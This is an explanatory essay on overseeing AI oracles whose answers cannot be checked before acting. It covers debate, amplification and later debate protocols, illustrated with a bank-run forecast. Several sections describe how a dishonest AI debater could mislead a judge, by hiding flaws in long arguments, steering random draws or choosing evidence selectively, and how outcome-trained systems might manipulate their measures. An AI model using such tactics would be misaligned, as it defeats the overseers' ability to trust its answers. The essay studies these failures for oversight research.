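# Overseeing oracle answers to questions that cannot be checked before acting

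## What is an oracle asked that cannot be checked in time?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. A person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

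The case for the restriction starts from what makes an AI system dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's group, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goals. An oracle may be very intelligent, but its designers have removed most of its means to act, and some designs aim to remove its goals too. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed body of data. Nothing in its training favours a forecast because of the forecast's effects. Earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligence after it was built, whereas this proposal trains the system in containment, so that it is unlikely to form preferences about the outside world at all.

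Two difficulties remain. First, even a perfectly confined AI "can affect the world through its answers", as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) write in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Second, a predictor without hidden goals can still be wrong, and Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. So someone has to judge whether the answers are right, even when no person could have worked them out. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and two proposals from 2018, debate and amplification, shaped much of the later work on it.

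### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and training rewards each of them for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it out as a game:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge, who is a person or a model standing in for a person, reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
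5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains by winning, the other loses.

The judge can simply be told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debate game is used for training, and the trained system can give its opening answer without a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the person's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they see nothing more they could say to change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is not a reason to stop, because the same judge might have felt certain of Bali after two statements and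 of Alaska after three.

The debaters don't list the merits of every destination. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The full tree of arguments and counterarguments is too big to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through it, and if both debaters choose their strongest move at every turn, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can read the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

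Debate depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies will lose to a refutation the judge can follow, and training will push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats the claim as an empirical question for each setting. Its own evidence came from a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate. The liar could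 choose misleading pixels but not forge them, so the judge did not have to check whether the evidence was real.

### Amplification

In amplification, which has no opponent, a person breaks a question too hard to answer alone into easier ones, puts those to copies of a model, and combines the replies. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. Someone choosing between Alaska and Bali this way might ask what each trip costs, how warm each place is in February, and whether their passport will come in time. The passport question splits again into how long the passport office takes and when the flight leaves. The result is a tree of subquestions with the original question at the top.

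*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how the training builds on itself. At first the model's replies are random and don't help the person. But the person can answer some simple questions unaided, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's simple answers to manage slightly harder questions, which the model also learns to answer. At every stage, the person working with several copies of the model does a little better than one copy alone, so the model has something to learn from. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

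They tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, using a hand-written program in place of a person. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Their training took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked answers. They acknowledge that this does not show whether people can break up messy real questions.

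### Why the reach could be so long

Both methods are meant to yield answers far beyond what the judge could produce alone, and a counting problem from Irving and colleagues helps show how. Suppose the question is how many primes are below a million. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes. Alice states a total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half the same way. After about twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

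The same branching lets amplification cover a large number of questions. If every question splits into five and the tree is ten levels deep, there are nearly ten million questions at the bottom, though no person handles more than five at once.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of computational complexity. A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone, but can check proposed solutions to harder ones, as with a completed sudoku. Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range. If the debaters play perfectly and the debate can grow in step with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Amplification, in its idealised form as recursion of comparable depth, covers the same class. They offer this as an analogy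 and do not expect real systems to get that far.

Either way, the process ends at leaf claims, which are small claims that the person must judge directly, such as "this number is prime" or "an expedited passport takes two weeks". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly describes debate as recursively reducing a difficult question to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

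A judge's errors on leaf claims can do disproportionate damage. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, constructed cases in which a learner with a faultless judge can make at most *d* mistakes, while *k* wrong verdicts force it to make on the order of *d* times *k*. They also point out that training may not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. And they suspect that an AI's advantage over people will come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people have not. If they are right, this is a problem for forecasting, because a good forecaster's advantage is presumably of that kind and the prime-counting argument does not cover it.

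Practice lags well behind theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

### The finance ministry

Suppose a finance ministry has an oracle, and rumours are spreading about a large bank. The ministry asks whether the bank will suffer a run, whether the government should guarantee the bank's deposits, and how a guarantee would affect banking over the next twenty years.

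A rumour that a bank will collapse can cause the collapse by sending enough savers to withdraw their money, because banks let savers withdraw at any moment but lend the money out for years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained this in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022), and deposit insurance can prevent it. Governments sometimes have to decide at short notice whether to offer such protection. At about 6.45 in the morning on 30 September 2008, Ireland announced a guarantee to halt a run on Anglo Irish Bank. It covered €440 billion of liabilities at six institutions for two years, and The Irish Times wrote a decade later that no Irish government decision had attracted more scrutiny.

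Suppose the ministry had asked its oracle for a mathematical proof instead. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater names the lemma that contains the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check immediately. If the proof fails, the ministry can discard it and has lost only a little time. Engineers can likewise run a program on test cases before anyone depends on it. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) contrasted problems like these with questions of public policy, which they called "wicked" problems. In mathematics or chess, they wrote, the solver can tell immediately how good an attempt is and can try again without penalty, but neither is possible in public policy.

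The judge can check some leaf claims about the bank like steps in a proof. For example, the judge can look up whether deposits fell last week, but not whether savers will queue outside on Monday. Irving and colleagues concede that their method for settling long simulations fails when chance is involved. Four obstacles keep the ministry from checking the answer, and they are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing about the rest.

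The most obvious obstacle is that the outcome, the later event that shows whether the answer was right, comes late. For the question about banking, the horizon (the time between answer and outcome) is twenty years. Rittel and Webber doubted that even waiting would be enough, because a policy's consequences keep spreading for a practically unlimited time and can turn from good to bad. Christiano and colleagues, who invented amplification, list long-term prediction among the tasks that lack a usable training signal, and they note that feedback such as several years of economic growth is very slow to learn from. The question about the run resolves much sooner, perhaps within days, but still too late for a minister who has to decide tonight.

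Waiting does not reveal what would have happened under an option nobody tried. To decide whether to guarantee the deposits, the ministry needs to compare two futures, but the country will live through only one of them. Irish ministers discussed alternatives on the night and discarded them. According to The Irish Times' *Alternative responses to crisis were overlooked*, the head of the later inquiry thought that buying time, even a week, would have been worthwhile, but nobody can observe what that week would have brought. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem in medicine, where nobody can score an oracle's answer on whether a treatment works unless somebody gives the treatment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because these do not show how decisions affect outcomes.

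An oracle's answer can also change the outcome it predicts. If a forecast of a bank run leaks, savers withdraw their money and the forecast comes true, perhaps at a bank that would otherwise have survived. If only the ministry reads it and promptly issues a guarantee, no run occurs and a sound forecast looks like a false alarm. Either way, the oracle's record of hits and misses partly reflects how people reacted to its forecasts. A prediction that is accurate once people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, avoids this effect because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

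Last, the decision happens only once. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can test the forecasts by counting the wet days. If the oracle gives a 70% chance of a run at this bank and no run comes, the ministry learns almost nothing about whether 70% was right, even if it sees the outcome the next morning. Rittel and Webber called every attempt at such a problem a "one-shot operation", because nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. In Ireland the guarantee ran for two years, and the parliamentary inquiry quoted the view that the government could do nothing viable about the weakest banks until September 2010, by which time "the damage was done".

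## What can settle a debate about the future?

Irving and colleagues noted in passing that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. They were discussing questions that involve too much information to show a judge, such as whether a photograph of the sky with ten billion pixels supports a theory about the early universe. Each debater can reveal small parts of the photograph, and the judge can rely on them as long as neither debater can fake a pixel. Debaters arguing about a hidden coin have no such evidence to show.

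Forecasting is like predicting how a coin will land before anyone has tossed it. The judge can learn that the coin landed heads in 48 of the last 100 tosses, which supports a probability of about a half but not the answer "heads". So debaters arguing about the future will usually do better to argue about a probability, which is harder to check than a pixel in an image.

### From the bank to the leaf claims

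Suppose Alice tells the finance ministry that the chance of a bank run on Monday is 70%, and Bob says 20%. Alice points out that deposits fell last week. Bob replies that they fall in that week every year, and the judge looks up both facts. Alice says the bank must repay a large short-term loan on Monday. Bob agrees, but says the lenders will renew it. The judge can't check this before Monday, so Alice asks for his reason. Bob answers that the same lenders renewed on nine of the last ten occasions, which the judge can check. They are left with the question of whether this Monday resembles those ten occasions, when no rumours were going round, and the judge can't look that up.

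Other branches of the debate are likely to end the same way. The debaters can replace a claim about the future with claims about the record and a claim that the future will resemble the record in the ways that matter. The judge can check the record but can only form an opinion about the resemblance.

Early experiments with human debaters had a similar limit. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a wrong one, and a non-expert judge had ten minutes to choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. One puzzle about a slinky, a toy spring, caused trouble because videos clearly showed what the slinky does, but no debater could find a convincing explanation. The team decided to avoid such questions. They did not expect debate to work when a debater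 can only say that the evidence shows something, without knowing why.

Many good forecasts probably rest on experience that is hard to put into an argument. Someone who has watched hundreds of banks, for example, may recognise that one is in trouble without being able to derive this in steps that a minister can follow. Researchers have proposed a separate method, called learning the prior, for this kind of knowledge.

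### Simulating the future by halves

Debaters could also try to settle a forecast by simulation, using a method from Irving and colleagues that resembles their way of counting primes. Suppose the ministry has a computer model of the bank that calculates each hour's withdrawals from the hour before by a fixed rule, and it wants to know how much cash will be left after 1,024 hours. The judge has time to work out only one hour. Alice states the bank's position at the end and at hour 512, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they split that half the same way. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single hour, and the judge works out that hour.

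The judge can use arithmetic to settle what the model predicts, but not whether real savers behave like the model.

Real savers don't follow fixed rules, so a better model would include chance, but then the method breaks down. Suppose a model runs for twenty hours, with a one in four chance in each hour that a large depositor leaves. Alice wants the judge to expect a run, so she reports a simulation in which a depositor leaves every hour. Bob can dispute any hour, but the judge will find only an event that had a one in four chance of happening. About five departures would be typical, and the chance of twenty is about one in a trillion, but the judge can't catch the lie by checking any single hour.

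Irving and colleagues considered three ways round this and found a flaw in each:

- **Fix the random numbers in advance.** This makes the simulation deterministic again, so halving works. But the debaters would have to learn how one particular string of random numbers plays out. Irving and colleagues thought practical systems were unlikely to manage this, especially in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. A real bank also comes with no list of random numbers to fix.
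- **Find a quantity that drifts implausibly.** In the example, Bob could count departures and point out that twenty is far too many. But Irving and colleagues did not believe that such a telltale quantity exists in general.
- **Show a different simulation.** Bob could present a run in which every step is just as plausible and the bank survives. That is evidence that single runs cannot settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could use the same move against a perfectly typical run.

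They left the problem open in 2018.

### Twenty steps that must all succeed

Debaters can avoid arguing about single runs by arguing about probabilities at every step. Suppose the ministry's question about the long-term effects of a guarantee comes down to whether the country will get through the next twenty years without another bank rescue. Alice says each year has a 0.90 chance of passing without a rescue if the earlier years did. Bob says 0.85. The judge cannot tell who is right about any year.

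Multiplying 0.90 by itself twenty times gives about 12%, and doing the same with 0.85 gives about 4%. Alice's forecast is three times Bob's. If they narrow the dispute by halves, as in the simulation, this is what the judge sees:

| Period in dispute | Alice | Bob | Alice's figure divided by Bob's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 12% | 4% | 3.1 |
| 10 years | 35% | 20% | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 59% | 44% | 1.3 |
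| 1 year | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |

When the debaters were counting primes, the disagreement stayed just as sharp as the question got smaller, because a number either is prime or isn't. Splitting a question about the future shrinks the disagreement too, so by the time the question is small enough for the judge, the difference is too small to see. Telling a probability of 0.90 from 0.85 by counting, with a 5% risk of error either way, would require a record of about 470 comparable years. No country has one, and pooling the records of many countries again raises the question of whether the cases are similar enough to compare.

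If the judge guessed too high for some years and too low for others, the errors would mostly cancel. But a dishonest debater will push every guess in the same direction.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. A ministry deciding whether to save for another rescue should save either way, since the chance of needing one is 88% or 96%. But if it is comparing the guarantee with another policy that has an 8% chance of avoiding a rescue, it needs to know who is right, because the guarantee's chance is either 12% or 4%.

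Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found a related imbalance in a simplified model where debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who will hear only a limited number of them. If a claim is true only when several facts all hold, the honest debater has to reveal all of them to prove it, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. If the debate is even one fact too short, the judge's final answer can have the largest possible error.

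### Many weak signs

Other forecasts rest on many small pieces of evidence instead of a chain of steps. These are harder to debate, because debate gets its efficiency from following a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work otherwise.

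Kovařík and Carey analysed a case where the pieces of evidence do add up. Suppose the odds of a run start at 1 to 9, a 10% chance, and each of six independent signs of trouble doubles them. The odds become 64 to 9, or 88%. (Kovařík and Carey measure evidence in "log-odds" because taking logarithms turns the doublings into additions.) A judge with time to hear only three of the signs arrives at 8 to 9, or 47%.

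In their model, both debaters present their strongest evidence first. The judge's error, in log-odds, is the difference in strength between the evidence each side had no time to present. If both sides leave out equally strong evidence, the judge still gets the right answer. But suppose the case for calm rests on three strong facts and the case for a run rests on forty weak signs. If each side can make only three points, the judge hears all the evidence for calm but only three of the forty signs of a run.

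This assumes a judge who updates perfectly on independent evidence. A falling share price, a rumour and a rise in withdrawals might all come from the same newspaper story, and a human judge could easily count that story three times.

Kovařík and Carey also offer a warning sign to look for before the outcome is known. If swapping the debaters' speaking order changes their results a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The test misses some failures. When the pieces of evidence are independent, the order makes no difference, but the judge can still be badly wrong because of what the debaters had no time to say.

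Debate also treats weak evidence unfairly. A debater can win by refuting a single point, so an opponent who relies on forty faint signs offers forty easy targets. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point can be attacked only for being overstated. That seems fair, but the judge must then decide whether 0.90 was an overstatement, which brings back the problem of the twenty years. They concede that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

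### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debate can also fail when both debaters know that an argument is wrong. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, a dishonest debater could make up a very large argument with a small flaw. The honest debater might know the argument had a flaw but not where it was. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show its flaw, so the dishonest debater won. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also affects amplification.

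*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that the product of two enormous primes is not prime, but it will not reveal the factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that being impractical. If he guesses, he will probably choose a range where Alice's claim is true, and the judge will side with her.

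A twenty-year projection of the banking system could easily have the same form, with perhaps two hundred assumptions, each of them reasonable. Bob may have good grounds for thinking the conclusion is wrong, for instance because such projections usually are, and still have no idea which assumption is wrong. In the arithmetic example, the quick test at least proves that the conclusion is false, but nobody has such a test for a twenty-year forecast. The judge can't distrust every argument that looks like this, because honest projections are also long and full of assumptions.

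### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

The simplest response to these difficulties is to let a debater answer that the question is too hard. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this answer, but only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise claiming ignorance would be the easiest way to win any debate.

They illustrate the idea with a board game. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have 100 moves to show who wins from a certain position, and Alice claims that 100 moves are not enough. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice has shown that it wasn't.

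In the debate about the next twenty years, Alice could drop her 12% estimate and claim that nobody can tell whether 12% or 4% is right. Bob would then have to give an argument that distinguishes the two. If he fails, the ministry gets "somewhere between 4% and 12%", which is less precise than it asked for but probably the best answer available.

Irving and colleagues prove nothing about how well this works with human judges. They expect a problem of balance, because debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance. They might not notice the opposite failure, where a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent could not persuade the judge of that. Irving and colleagues consider this failure much worse: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Even if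 a debater defends an admission of ignorance well, the ministry learns only that this debate could not settle whether a rescue will happen.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Five years after the original proposal, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found a way to stop a debater from choosing the dice. Alice and Bob start from a procedure that everyone has agreed on, some of whose steps involve chance or human judgement. The debate then runs as follows:

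1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the step comes out as "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each obtain a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other debater. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither debater can steer it.
3. If the result is no higher than the probability Alice stated, the step counts as "yes". Otherwise, it counts as "no".
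4. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then samples that step many times and compares the frequency of "yes" with what Alice said. Alice loses if the two are too far apart.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the answer.

This fixes the flaw in the bank simulation. Alice could no longer make a depositor leave every hour, because she would control only the stated probability, which Bob can have checked.

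The method guarantees that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computing than the procedure itself, and the judge needs far less.

The method assumes that the debaters can write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and that they can predict human judgements accurately. It also assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to the individual steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, *K*. If every step's probability shifts by some small amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K* times as much. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves work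 only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

The twenty-year forecast fails that condition. Raising every year's chance from 0.90 to 1 raises the overall chance from 12% to 100%, so *K* is about 9. The square root of 20 is only about 4.5, so the judge might as well examine all twenty years. The method also answers only yes-or-no questions, and only when the agreed procedure gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. If the ministry simulated the twenty years and asked whether they went well, the answer would be "no" whether the chance of success was 12% or 4%.

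But the bigger difficulty for forecasting is the fourth step, where the judge samples the disputed step. In the formal model, the disputed step can be a human judgement or an observation of the world, as long as someone can repeat it. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million samples. Those constants are presumably loose, but the ministry can observe next Monday only once, so the disputed step has to be a human judgement.

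Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how this would work with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob disputes this, and the question goes to human raters. If about 75% of them see the flaw, Alice wins. This is reasonable for a question about the quality of a study, because informed opinion is close to what the question is asking about. But if Alice says there is a 90% chance that next year will pass without a bank rescue, the same rule makes her the winner when 90% of the raters expect no rescue. The ministry could measure the raters' opinion more precisely by asking more of them, but it would learn nothing more about the banks.

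### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write everything out. The 2025 protocol again allows a claim to be broken into parts. Alice, the prover, breaks up the claim, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each part. He doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction. In the last round, the judge directly decides the claim that remains.

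Alice can't profit from a flaw that she can't find herself. Suppose she has hidden one false claim among twenty and can't tell which it is. Bob can give each claim a 5% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 5 percentage points and she earns almost nothing. If she tries the same trick with the next set of twenty, his error shrinks to a quarter of a percentage point.

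Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits what she can gain by lying and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. The increase is moderate only if claims are broken into few parts at a time, because it includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of parts. For twenty parts, that factor is about a billion billion.

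For an honest Alice to win, her argument must also be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most some small chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most ρ times that chance. Suppose a claim about a drug holds if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a claim that needs twenty things to go right, ρ is 20. If the errors always fall on different parts, a 5% chance of error in each part makes the conclusion certain to be wrong. Breaking the claim into halves doesn't help, because the instability multiplies at each level.

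If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses, even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. A forecaster could object that some events do depend on twenty things going right. The ministry would lose some correct forecasts under this protocol, but it would also be protected against false ones. That seems worthwhile if the ministry would otherwise believe whichever debater hides flaws better.

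The guarantee applies on average over many questions. If the conditions hold on almost all of them and training goes as intended, Alice will answer almost all of them correctly. She could still be wrong about a particular bank on a particular night, and a question about a banking crisis is unusual enough that the average could hide such an error. A revision in July 2026 also corrected the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

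"Correctly" means in agreement with the judge's verdicts on the leaf claims. For example, if the leaf claim is that 2031 will pass without a rescue, Bob's probability counts as accurate when it matches the judge's opinion.

### An instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into parts and answers each one. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the parts, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter more, and the debate continues there. When they reach a leaf claim, Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

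Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, because he can check papers at random. If Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her and most don't, at least a quarter of her supporting papers must be bad, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

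If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so 300 debates would expose it about 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every leaf claim would mean judging 970,299 of them.

The guarantee is stronger than the one from 2025 in two ways. It holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that the new protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that it uses about as few judgements as possible for each particular argument. No protocol that uses human judgement only by asking it questions can do substantially better.

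In the twenty-year forecast, the claim that all twenty years will go well has a sensitivity of 20, and Alice loses. But the ministry could instead ask whether the chance of this is above 8%. Alice says yes, arguing that each year has a 0.90 chance of going well rather than 0.85. She would have to be wrong about eight of the years before the overall chance fell below 8%, so the sensitivity is 20 divided by 8, or 2.5. This argument is more stable than the one about the papers. If her overall claim is false, Bob has at least a 40% chance of picking a year she got wrong.

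Say he picks the thirteenth year. The protocol has dealt with the multiplication, the hidden flaws and the dishonest choice of evidence, but the judge still has to decide whether the chance of that year going well is 0.90 or 0.85, and nobody in the debate can tell.

### Whose answer the debaters learn to give

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. This does little harm when a leaf claim is about last week's deposits, because the judge can look them up. But if the claim is about the future, the theorems guarantee only agreement with what a careful judge would think. To use the result to predict the event, the ministry must also assume that the judge's opinions about such claims are usually right, which the theorems do not establish.

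The 2023 paper lists judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem, and the 2025 paper leaves systematic human error to future work. The problem looks serious because Lechner and colleagues found cases in which wrong verdicts multiply a learner's mistakes. A program that learns directly from labelled examples makes only about one extra mistake for each wrong label, plus a smaller term, but in a debate the learner's error rate may never fall to the judge's. The learner in their model sees only the verdicts, never the true answers, and a debater trained on twenty-year forecasts would be in the same position.

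Training could even work against a well-informed oracle. In the 2023 scheme, the debaters learn to predict the answers that human raters would give. Suppose an oracle has learned from the records of thousands of banks that the chance of a quiet year is 0.85, but can't turn this knowledge into an argument the raters will accept. If the raters' verdicts come out at 0.90, the debater that says 0.90 wins.

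## Can amplification build a forecast from smaller questions?

Amplification also ends in small questions that somebody must answer. People could trust a forecast built from those answers because each step was sound, even though nobody can yet compare the forecast with the outcome. This is process supervision, in which people judge the steps of a system's reasoning instead of its result.

In 2022, the research organisation Ought argued for process supervision. Developers usually train AI systems on outcomes, measuring how well the whole system performs and adjusting its parts to raise the score. But Ought named multi-decade forecasting and public policy among the tasks for which collecting outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It also argued that a system trained on outcomes may learn to manipulate whatever people use to measure them, and that judging the process instead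 avoids this.

People already trust some answers because of how others reached them. Archaeologists have no record of when people made the first stone tools, so they date the sediment around them using iron-bearing minerals, which preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when the layer formed. They trust the date because they trust each step. Those steps have presumably worked on layers whose age was known in other ways, but the steps in a forecast about banks may not have been tested like this.

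### Breaking down the question about the guarantee

Ought's own example is someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would do them good, and who finds, screens and combines the relevant studies. The same procedure would suit the ministry's question about what a guarantee will do to banking over twenty years:

1. Make the question precise. It might become "Will the state have to rescue another bank within twenty years?"
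2. List earlier guarantees in any country.
3. For each one, ask whether it covered similar debts, whether the country's banks were similar, and whether a reliable record of the next twenty years exists.
4. Drop the guarantees that fail any of these tests.
5. Combine the rest into an answer.
6. If none are left, loosen the tests and start again.

Suppose the search finds 30 guarantees and 12 of them pass. Another rescue followed within twenty years in 5 of the 12, which gives a starting figure of 42%. Copies of the model can then answer further questions whose answers a person can judge tonight, such as whether this country's banks hold more capital than the banks in those 12 cases did, and how much difference capital made.

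The forecast depends mostly on the third step. If a slightly looser definition of "similar" includes 20 guarantees, and a rescue followed 6 of them, the figure drops to 30%. A careful reviewer might approve either version. Process supervision would catch a misread study or a forgotten country, but here it leaves the ministry with two reasonable procedures whose answers differ by 12 percentage points. A long breakdown can also contain a flaw that nobody can find, as with the obfuscated arguments that are a problem for debate.

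### Predicting what a careful researcher will conclude

Amplification relies on a model to predict what a careful person would conclude. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment from 2019 to 2020, partly inspired by amplification, in which human forecasters made these predictions instead of a model.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of European industrialisation. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. The forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research.

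The organisers paid forecasters more the further they beat the group's combined forecast. Nobody knew in advance which claims Van Nostrand would research, so the forecasters had a reason to work on all of them. This could make the method useful on a larger scale. For example, she might research only ten of a hundred claims while the forecasters predict her view of every one.

She then spent six hours on eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. She could read the facts and sources that forecasters had collected, but the organisers had removed their opinions. When she saw the forecasts, she changed none of her conclusions. She later spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others after a week. The organisers found her judgements highly consistent.

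The main group had 19 forecasters, recruited through effective altruism events and forecasting sites. They predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions much better than she did in her own three-minute estimates. Their combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, where 0 is perfect. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that turns out to be true. Her estimates scored about −4, which is like giving it a 5% chance.

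A second group, recruited from a website for paid online tasks, also scored about −4. They put in less effort, and the organisers did not tell them whose judgement they were predicting, so the comparison is weak evidence about who is good at this.

Asking the 19 forecasters about a claim cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. But most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have done nearly as well for less.

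The organisers called the project an exploration, and eight claims is a small sample. Van Nostrand had also read the forecasters' sources, which may have moved her conclusions closer to theirs. The result is still encouraging for amplification because it suggests that people can predict a careful judgement without repeating all the work behind it.

It is less encouraging for forecasting, because the scores measured agreement with Van Nostrand, and her conclusion about a future event would only be a forecast.

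### Knowledge that has no reasons to break down

Ought worried that process supervision would lose out to training on outcomes. Researchers in computer vision and language processing first built systems from understandable parts, then replaced them with networks trained as a whole, which performed much better. According to Ought, training a system as a whole can almost always improve it on any single measure, but its parts soon stop having separate meanings.

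One likely reason for the improvement is that much useful knowledge, such as what someone learns from watching hundreds of banks, isn't a series of reasoning steps. Paul Christiano raised this as an objection to both debate and amplification in 2020. If the ministry breaks "Will this bank suffer a run?" into smaller questions, the answers may never add up to what the oracle has learned, because it did not learn by answering smaller questions.

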